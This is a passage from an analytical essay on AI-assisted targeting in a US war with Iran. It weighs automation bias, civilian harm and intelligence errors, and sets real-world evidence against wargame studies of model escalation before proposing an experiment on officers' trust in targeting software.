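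Boyd would probably have been less surprised, because he argued that tempo helps when the enemy can no longer adapt. Iran could still adapt after losing its leader on the first day. It replaced him with his son and shifted the fight to shipping, where the number of buildings American forces could hit per day mattered much less.

Fast targeting still greatly helps a commander who needs to destroy missile launchers before they fire. Feldstein's objection is to counting strikes because they are easy to count. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody questions. Software that copies existing practice can repeat those assumptions faster. He therefore cares more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or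 a machine decides.

### What a war and a wargame can each show

The war revealed failures that no wargame designer had been looking for. In an experiment on automation bias, researchers give people a wrong recommendation and record whether they follow it. Most researchers would not have thought to test whether officers believe the software has a safeguard it lacks, or whether an analyst's warning stays for seven years in a database that nobody else can see. Such failures come from contracts, staffing and habits, which have little time to develop among officers who meet for an afternoon.

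Real use also showed how AI could cause a crisis without recommending force. In September, CNN reported that intelligence produced with AI had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were already moving to make the ship submit to an inspection when the error was discovered, and one source said the incident had nearly started a war. The story appears in Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. It rests on anonymous sources, and the software involved may not have been a language model. Still, the escalation studies mostly tested how models respond to briefings written by researchers, and did not test how human leaders respond when a model gets the briefing wrong.

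The war provides almost no evidence on the central question of those studies, whether models escalate more than people. Trump ordered the attack, and nobody has publicly reported that a model played any part in that decision. Nobody can rerun the war with slower targeting or a full civilian-harm team, whereas a wargame's organisers can change one condition and play again. They also have a complete record of what the model proposed and how the players responded. Maven's logs may contain such records for Iran, but the Pentagon has not released them, and the people who describe them have an interest in protecting their careers, their contracts or the case for the war.

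Researchers could combine the two by basing an experiment on the Minab file. Officers would review 50 targets, five of which had become schools or clinics since the database was last updated, and could open recent images of them. Some officers would have 15 minutes per target and others two. Half of each group would be told that the software checks for outdated intelligence, and the other half that it does not. If haste is the main problem, officers with two minutes should miss more of the five, whatever they were told about the software. If misplaced trust is the main problem, officers told that the software checks should miss more, even with 15 minutes per target. The remedies would differ, because longer reviews would do little if officers saw no reason to open the images.
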